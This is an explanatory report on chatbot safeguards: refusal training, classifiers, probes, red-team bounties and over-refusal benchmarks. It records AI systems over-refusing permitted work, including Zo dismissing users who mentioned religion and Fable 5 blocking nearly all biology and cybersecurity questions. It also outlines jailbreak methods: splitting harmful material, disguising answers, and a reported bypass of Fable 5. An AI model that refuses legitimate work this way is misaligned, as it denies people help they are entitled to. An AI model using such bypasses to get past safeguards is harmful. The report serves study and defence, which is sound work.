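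OpenAI has put more effort into adversarial training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against automated attackers, including GPT-Red. The share of indirect prompt injections (hidden instructions, GPT-Red's specialty) that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts failures by a factor of about 18. GPT-Red was used in both the training and these tests, so the result is close to a best case for the method.

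Jailbreaks are a harder test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons may make older models look worse than they are, because attackers wrote the prompts in the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half of that set from an attacker it had kept out of training. It also used unfamiliar attackers that adapt over several messages, and Astra again did better than earlier models. These results are evidence of protection beyond the set A in the formula. But OpenAI built or chose the unfamiliar attackers too, and a method that none of them uses could still work. The tests covered only the model, without the filters OpenAI runs around it.

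### Languages with little training text

Anthropic's percentages combine results from seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), so a weak result in one of them may not show. The percentages also don't cover the thousands of other languages. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 tests had encouraging results, but they too used languages with plenty of text online.

Safety training is less effective in languages with little available text. *LSR* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that preference training reduced harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but by only 20% in poorly resourced ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is simply because models understand poorly resourced languages less well. In lower-resource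 languages, models often answered harmful requests they should have refused, while continuing to answer harmless ones, and their internal states still distinguished the two.

The researchers then intervened in those internal states. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and in these they found a direction that marks requests as harmful in well-resourced languages. They added it during processing:

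new state = old state + λ × harmfulness direction

Adding the direction with a large enough λ made the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages again, and removing it reduced refusals. These languages needed a larger λ than English-like ones, apparently because the model's own signal was weaker in them. So the model detects the harm, as it does deep into a half-written answer, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

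This might make repairs easier, since a developer could use the refusal direction from English instead of collecting refusals in every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that success depends on the source language. It re-examined a claim that the refusal direction is the same in all languages, which came from a study of 14 languages, only one of which, Yoruba, was truly low-resource. Directions taken from languages in which a model already refuses fairly well did transfer broadly, but those taken from the languages with the worst protection failed to control refusals reliably in any language, including the others in that group.

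These experiments measured activity inside models, which outsiders can do only when the weights are public, so they don't establish how large the gap is in Claude or ChatGPT. Testing those commercial systems wouldn't need the weights, only harmful requests in the right languages and people able to judge the answers. According to *LSR*, organisations in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries already use leading AI systems for health and legal work without safety tests in their users' languages.

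## Filters that check what goes in and out

Unlike refusal training, a filter leaves the chatbot's model unchanged. It scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful, and the developer picks a threshold:

block if score > threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations.

An input filter checks only what the user sends. It can stop a request before the chatbot's model starts answering, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output filter checks the answer itself, so it can catch a plainly harmful answer however cleverly the request was worded. But some answers are hard to judge without the question. For example, "Yes, that should be enough" is fine after a question about party food and alarming after one about an overdose. An exchange filter therefore checks the question and answer together. Anthropic has tried all three designs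 on its Claude models.

### From a written list to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first version. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The researchers turn the list into a filter in three steps:

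1. A language model with no safety training writes requests covering both halves of the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software makes the examples more varied by translating them, rewording them and adding known types of jailbreak. A language model also writes new attacks.
3. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors, then train the filter on the whole set.

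To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and repeats the steps. The list's permitted half is essential for limiting over-refusal, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry might also block chemistry homework.

The first version used separate input and output filters. Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so the output filter couldn't wait for the end. The researchers trained it to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. Once that estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. In one test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after that point, which produced what looked like a successful universal jailbreak even though the filter had detected the harm.

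### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for finding one strategy that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on a rubric as answers from a model without safeguards.

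The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. They knew how the system was built and could resubmit after feedback, so this was a fairly demanding test. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

To compare the safeguards, the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% of the time on one with refusal training. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without safeguards, probably because many testers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer very harmful.

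An improved version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. With the broader CBRN list, the improved methods gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so the small increase for chemical weapons can't be used to estimate how many harmless requests a filter with wider coverage would refuse.

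For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its filters that targeted chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past the filters on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could update a live product as soon as it noticed a weakness.

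### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aimed to fix two general weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the first version. Attackers could split harmful material into pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Such tricks can make the answers much worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce the quality of the answers less.

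The researchers first replaced the two filters with one exchange classifier. It checks the user's message, then keeps checking the answer together with that message as the chatbot writes. This used 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the output.

Testers attacked both designs using eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight, each at least half as well as an unprotected model would. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

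### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a strong filter on all of them is wasteful. The next version used a smaller filter to read everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger one:

average cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

The first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second on all traffic (1/3 + 0.1). A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so developers can set that stage to flag traffic readily. They have to, because an attack that it misses never reaches the stronger filter.

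Newer models and more efficient software cut the total cost further, to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The final version uses a still cheaper first stage, called a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state at each token. It multiplies each number in that state (an "activation") by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

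zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^−zₜ)

Here aₜ stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights, and b for a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 4 gives 98%. The chatbot's model already calculates the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

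Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening and then diverge, with one becoming harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens, and gave the error at each position a weight:

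weight at t = e^(average z at t) / sum of e^(average z) over all positions

Positions where the probe detects no harm then have little effect on training, while confident false alarms have a large effect. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from triggering the filter.

In the production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores before converting them into a probability:

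final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a collection of past attacks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than a pair of separate filters. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is what layered safeguards need. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Real traffic refused |
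|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

### How much the redesign improved

The clearest improvement is that the filters need less computation than before. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

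It is less certain how much harder the system is to break. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and none of their attacks answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. But at the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and by chance would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the tests, replacing four of the eight questions partway through the series and raising the rewards for universal attacks. It began giving testers sample questions with their scoring rubrics too, which should have made their job easier.

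In the bounty programme, no single attack got the two-stage version to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak for the production system is therefore only modest evidence that none exists. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

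The refusal rate fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the final rate of 0.05% with an earlier 0.38%, which came from a different filter and a small sample. In the later paper, Anthropic's implementation of the first design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, though people who ask about chemistry or biology may see far more refusals.

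The exchange classifier was built to fix weaknesses that testers had already found, and later versions mostly reduced the computation needed to do this. All of these figures are for CBRN weapons. The filters were not trained to detect hate speech or harassment, so the results give no reason to expect protection against either.

### Changing the list after release

Anthropic now uses similar filters for cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic has published a list of cybersecurity uses in four tiers, from prohibited (such as developing malware) to benign (such as fixing known software flaws). These filters don't cover scams that involve no malware, although a separate filter may.

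The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak may then get answers only to requests inside the margin, while dangerous requests stay blocked. A larger margin gives more protection but inconveniences more legitimate users.

Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government responded with export controls, and the company suspended access for everyone. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. The filter works in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

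In August Anthropic relaxed its biology filter, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the constitution with outside experts' advice, making new training data from it, and retraining the filter. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but gives no comparable figure for how many attacks the old and new versions miss.

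For harms that are too varied for such a narrow list, Anthropic also has the model review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each response, telling the model to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, including one that may break the company's usage policy. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would cause a lot of false alarms in a system that blocked answers, but it is more tolerable for choosing conversations to investigate. Since the comparison is with another classifier, it can't reveal harms that both methods miss.

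### Filters for smaller developers

A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations, so it can't add its own probe. But it can download an open filter and run it on the text. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, compares open filters that have 0.6 billion to 20 billion weights. Most have a fixed set of harm categories. A few newer ones, such as NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, let the developer define others.

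These filters can do well on published tests and badly on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. These are the results for five of the ten:

| Filter | Public prompts classified correctly | New prompts classified correctly | All harmless prompts allowed |
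|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. But Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard also did worse on the harmful prompts alone, catching about 90% of the public ones and only around a third of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of each, so its score fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that it may be a better choice against new attacks, but it also didn't allow about a third of the harmless prompts.

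Many of the new prompts put the request in a professional setting and avoided openly harmful words. Some could pass for ordinary business questions, so allowing them wasn't always an obvious mistake. Young also tested only single messages in English. Even so, a small company's filter would face these conditions every day.

Two of the filters sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of classifying the request. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Both are adapted from general language models, and Young suspects that some prompts made them revert to answering requests. A user would not normally see a filter's output, but the developer's software would have to block or allow the message without a classification.

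*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a widely used filter with 184 million weights. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unfamiliar prompts. A score of zero means it caught none of the harmful prompts. *GuardNet* attributes the perfect score to memorisation. The two tests may also have contained different kinds of attack, but either way, the perfect score would mislead a developer who relied on it to choose a filter.

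A single filter may also struggle to learn many kinds of harm at once. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested filters on 32,460 examples that people had labelled, covering 15 categories. They found that the categories need different dividing lines between safe and unsafe, and that these interfere with one another when one model learns them all. Their alternative, RouteGuard, sends each case to a specialised filter. It outperformed strong single filters both at detecting specific threats and on unfamiliar data. A developer can add a specialised filter for a new threat, but someone first has to recognise the threat and collect examples of it.

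## Harmless requests that get refused

Wherever a developer sets a filter's threshold, some harmless exchanges will score above it and some harmful ones below. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and refusal training involves much the same choice. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

Suppose a filter's scores for harmless exchanges follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for harmful ones follow a bell curve centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A better filter moves the centre of the second curve to 4:

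| Filter | Blocks scores above | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lenient setting | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Original, strict setting | 1 | 98% | 16% |
| Better | 2.5 | 93% | 0.6% |

The strict setting lets through far fewer harmful exchanges than the lenient one, but it blocks seven times as many harmless ones. The better filter lets through fewer harmful exchanges than the lenient setting and also blocks fewer harmless ones.

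### Why most blocked exchanges are harmless

Harmful exchanges are rare, so even a very good filter can block mostly harmless ones. Take a chatbot that handles 10 million exchanges a day, with a filter that blocks 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its production weapons filter. That comes to 5,000 blocked exchanges a day. Assume that 100 of the 10 million are truly harmful and the filter catches 95 of them:

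harmless share of blocked exchanges = (5,000 − 95) / 5,000 ≈ 98%

The same filter blocks only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Both figures are correct, and critics and defenders of the filter can each cite the one that suits them.

At the 0.38% block rate from one of Anthropic's earlier tests, the filter would block 38,000 exchanges a day. Even if it caught all 100 harmful ones, 99.7% of the blocked exchanges would be harmless. Catching the last five harmful exchanges would mean blocking about 33,000 more harmless ones, or 6,600 for each additional harmful exchange caught.

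The weakest assumption here is the number of harmful exchanges, which no developer knows. If there were 1,000 and the filter caught 950, the harmless share at the 0.05% rate would fall to 81%.

Whether a block is worthwhile also depends on how bad each mistake is. Blocking does more good than harm on average when:

P(harmful) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × cost of a wrong refusal

At the 0.05% rate, the filter blocks about 52 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so its blocks are worthwhile overall if missing a harmful exchange is more than 52 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Moving to 0.38% is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 6,600 times as bad. That ratio is easy to believe for real help with a biological weapon but not for a rude joke, which is a good reason to set different thresholds for different harms.

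### Zo

Nine months after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft launched an extremely strict successor, Zo, on the messaging app Kik. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. When asked whether Donald Trump, then the president-elect, was racist, it replied that "that kinda language is just not a good look". Microsoft's caution about such subjects was understandable after Tay.

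Zo reacted to words regardless of what the user meant by them. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* draws on more than a year of on-and-off chats with it. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the message added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It brushed off a remark that a song had played at the user's bar mitzvah, but replied casually to a mention of church on Sunday. If a user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation.

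Quartz called this "censorship without context". Zo was aimed at teenagers, who are much more likely than trolls to mention a bar mitzvah. The blocked terms largely matched the abuse that trolls had fed to Tay, so some of the people who got cold replies belonged to the groups the abuse had targeted. Quartz also predicted that trolls would find a way around the list. The article is an opinion piece based on one person's chats, but the paired messages are good evidence, since adding a few words changed the reply from sympathetic to dismissive.

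Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation", and declined to explain Zo's reaction to "bar mitzvah". Shortly after Quartz asked about the problems, Zo became a little more tolerant of some terms. When a user typed "Jews" or "Arabs", it would try to change the subject, though it still eventually left the conversation.

Microsoft's chatbot Zo was filtered with a list of words, which is a poor classifier, so it refused harmless conversations and still produced offensive output. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that Zo called the Qur'an "very violent", an error that Microsoft said it had corrected.

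Other companies had narrower remedies for what went wrong with Tay. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, let its bots remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they would remember for all users. This addressed the way Tay had picked up abuse, without putting any topic off limits. The company's chief executive told Quartz that organised trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt one of its bots and failed.

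### Tests for over-refusal

Researchers have since turned this kind of comparison into standard tests. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model could otherwise get full marks by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 chatbot refused many of the safe prompts. Later models have done much better, with o1 already scoring 94% in 2024, so XSTest is now of little use for comparing them.

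OR-Bench, from 2024, is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. Its developers had language models write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones on similar subjects, then used other models to check the results. They also picked out about 1,000 especially hard prompts and added 600 that a model should refuse. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended strongly to refuse more of the harmless ones.

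We would expect this pattern if developers were mostly choosing different thresholds for classifiers of similar quality. But a correlation across models doesn't prove that making a particular model safer must make it refuse more harmless requests. With so many machine-written and machine-checked prompts, a careful person might also decline some of those labelled harmless.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a 2026 test that relies on human experts instead. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 biology prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. The prompts fall into three groups:

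| Group | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk information | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related but harmless biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio ran the test on 52 models released between 2022 and 2026. The least cautious refused under 10% of the dangerous prompts in the first two groups combined, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. The models differed much less on the harmless prompts. Many answered every one, and none answered fewer than 75%. The safest models answered somewhat fewer harmless prompts, so the trade-off seen in OR-Bench hasn't disappeared, but most of their mistakes were on questions close to dangerous subjects.

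The best evidence that a developer can get a model to refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio tested it repeatedly over about three months, during which Google began blocking some requests outside the model itself. Refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, while refusals of harmless ones did not rise. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts over the same period, so a score may be out of date within weeks. BioTIER doesn't yet test jailbreaks or languages other than English, and its 144 harmless prompts are too few to reliably detect a small rise in over-refusal.

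Artificial Analysis built its December 2026 safety index partly from a version of OR-Bench. The index compares how models respond to harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, and combines the results into one score that gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the correct answers easier to agree on but leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. A high score is therefore weak evidence about over-refusal in subjects like the ones Zo refused to discuss.

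### When the refusals fall on specialists

A low average refusal rate across all users can hide a filter that makes a chatbot nearly useless to some of them. Claude Fable 5 was an extreme example when Anthropic released it in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The filters also diverted about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and evaluators found science questions among those flagged as "cybersecurity or biology".

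Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. In the first, an optional fallback let Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answer whatever Fable 5's filters blocked, and Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 93.18%. In the second, Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, and Fable 5 fell to 94th with 55.56%. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who read only the overall result would not have seen how much the filters affected science questions.

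The gap between the two GPQA scores also shows how much a fallback can reduce the harm from a wrong refusal. The filters must have blocked at least 37% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 then answered that many correctly. Anthropic's own apps switched to the weaker model automatically, but customers using Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. The fallback also helps less when someone needs the stronger model's extra ability.

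Anthropic relaxed the biology filter in August and said users would see far fewer interruptions to questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but it kept sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Legitimate work in these fields can involve dangerous material. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic still runs these checks on every request to Fable 5.2, its newest Fable model, and says it is working to reduce false positives.

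The most serious reported case of over-refusal appears in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. According to the article, Claude's restrictions in 2026 blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. The article gives no source for this claim and doesn't describe the request, the version of Claude or any effect on the response to the outbreak.

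The CDC's access to Claude is also unclear. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, was cutting off its staff's access because President Trump had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This was apparently before the outbreak response, so it isn't obvious how the researchers were using Claude at all. The block is plausible, since Anthropic restricts virology, among other subjects, but there is no good evidence that it delayed anything.

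Developers mainly offer such users trusted access, which gives verified researchers a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic now runs a verification programme for life scientists, and BioTIER's middle group is based on the assumption that something like it exists. Verification can also wrongly exclude people. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher complains that such schemes favour selected institutions over ordinary academics, including those in Brazil. This is one user's view, but a small university laboratory may well find it harder to prove its credentials than a large drug company.

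### Judging the answer as well as the request

Ordinary refusal training asks the model to decide whether to help. For a question about setting off fireworks, which might come from someone planning a display or someone planning an attack, both a full answer and a flat refusal could be wrong. OpenAI's "safe completions", which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, train the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The training scores the answer from 0 to 1 on two scales and multiplies them:

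reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so helpfulness can't make up for an unsafe answer. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A polite refusal that points to other resources might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over both.

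OpenAI compared GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It also trained two versions of the same model, one with each method. In both comparisons, safe completions made answers safer and more helpful, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The second comparison is better evidence for the method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. However, OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself. An attacker may also still be able to combine several answers that are each safe alone into something dangerous.

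The method evidently didn't stop every dangerous answer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and some got step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

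Red teams can also score both the request and the answer. Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, described its method in November 2026 in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders first judge the request, before they read the reply. Otherwise, the same request would look innocent if the reply was harmless and malicious if it was dangerous. The graders then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

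Scale combines the two scores to rate how serious the failure is. If a model writes a working tool that scans for security weaknesses, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool are scored the same as a complete one.

Scale also has its testers write requests on one topic in four ways, to check that the model's caution rises with the risk. A model that refuses a legitimate version also fails. This tests judgement more fairly than counting refusals does, though it depends on graders agreeing about what a request means. Scale has an interest in persuading developers that they need such detailed testing.

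Scale Labs studied how often models refuse authorised defensive work, using 2,390 real interactions from a student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Defenders use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers, so a single message often doesn't show which side the user is on.

### Is the price worth paying?

Anthropic argues that the possible harm is large enough to justify many wrong refusals. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons that they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic also points out that a more precise filter didn't exist yet. Waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so a broad filter let everyone outside biology use Fable 5 sooner. This is a fair argument for a temporary measure, and Anthropic did narrow the filter two months later, but it is less persuasive for the professional biologists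 who were still waiting after that.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic made its safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it knew users would find this frustrating. In its published list of cyber uses, the company admits that the filters block "a large fraction" of low-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They also block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate testers.

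Critics answer that these burdens fall on defenders, while attackers use other tools. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to a live attack, while their opponents face no such limits. Anthropic lists incident response among the uses that its filters are not meant to block. If Claude is refusing requests from those teams, the refusals are therefore filter mistakes rather than Anthropic's policy, although the distinction matters little to a team in the middle of an attack.

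Some evidence suggests that attackers do have alternatives. In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts and used an automated judge to identify answers specific enough to act on. The most permissive, an open-weight model that anyone can download, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the lowest two were under 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing to explain a basic security tool does not protect anyone.

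That is probably right for a basic tool, but it doesn't follow for the most dangerous requests, because an open model's answer may be specific without being as good as a leading closed model's. SecureBio makes a similar argument about biology, where even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. It estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. If so, a strict filter on a new closed model keeps attackers from easily getting the same help for a few months, and becomes less useful as open models catch up.

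If nine in ten of the harmful users whom a filter stops would get equally good help elsewhere, each catch prevents only a tenth as much harm. In the earlier calculation, a miss would then have to be about 520 times as bad as a wrong refusal, instead of 52, for the 0.05% filter to be worthwhile. A miss involving mass-casualty weapons may easily exceed that ratio, but one involving ordinary software flaws may not. Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but prefers to let it find and fix those they can.

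## Whether a defence against one attack stops the next

A safeguard's refusals are easier to justify if it also stops attacks its developer hasn't seen. Researchers can test this most cleanly by keeping the harm the same and changing only the attack. Facebook's AI researchers did this in 2019 with a filter for offensive language, and cited Tay as an example of why such filters need to withstand deliberate attack.

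### Three rounds of breaking and fixing

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. Once the researchers had 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, they retrained it on them and had workers attack the new version.

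The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Workers wrote new messages each time, so the classifier had learned more than a list of old ones. The researchers also trained a comparison classifier on 1,000 offensive messages whose writers weren't trying to fool anything. On the third round's attacks, it had an F1 score of 12.3 out of 100, while a classifier trained only on the first round's attacks scored 32.1. Training on earlier attacks therefore helped against later ones, but the classifier still made many mistakes.

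The messages that fooled the classifier were subtler than ordinary insults. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of the ordinary ones contained profanity, compared with none of the first-round attacks. The attacks used negation, figurative language and knowledge about the world more often. One mentioned "snakes hiding in the grass", which is offensive only as a description of people.

The final classifier improved partly because it flagged messages more readily. On the original Wikipedia comments, it caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%.

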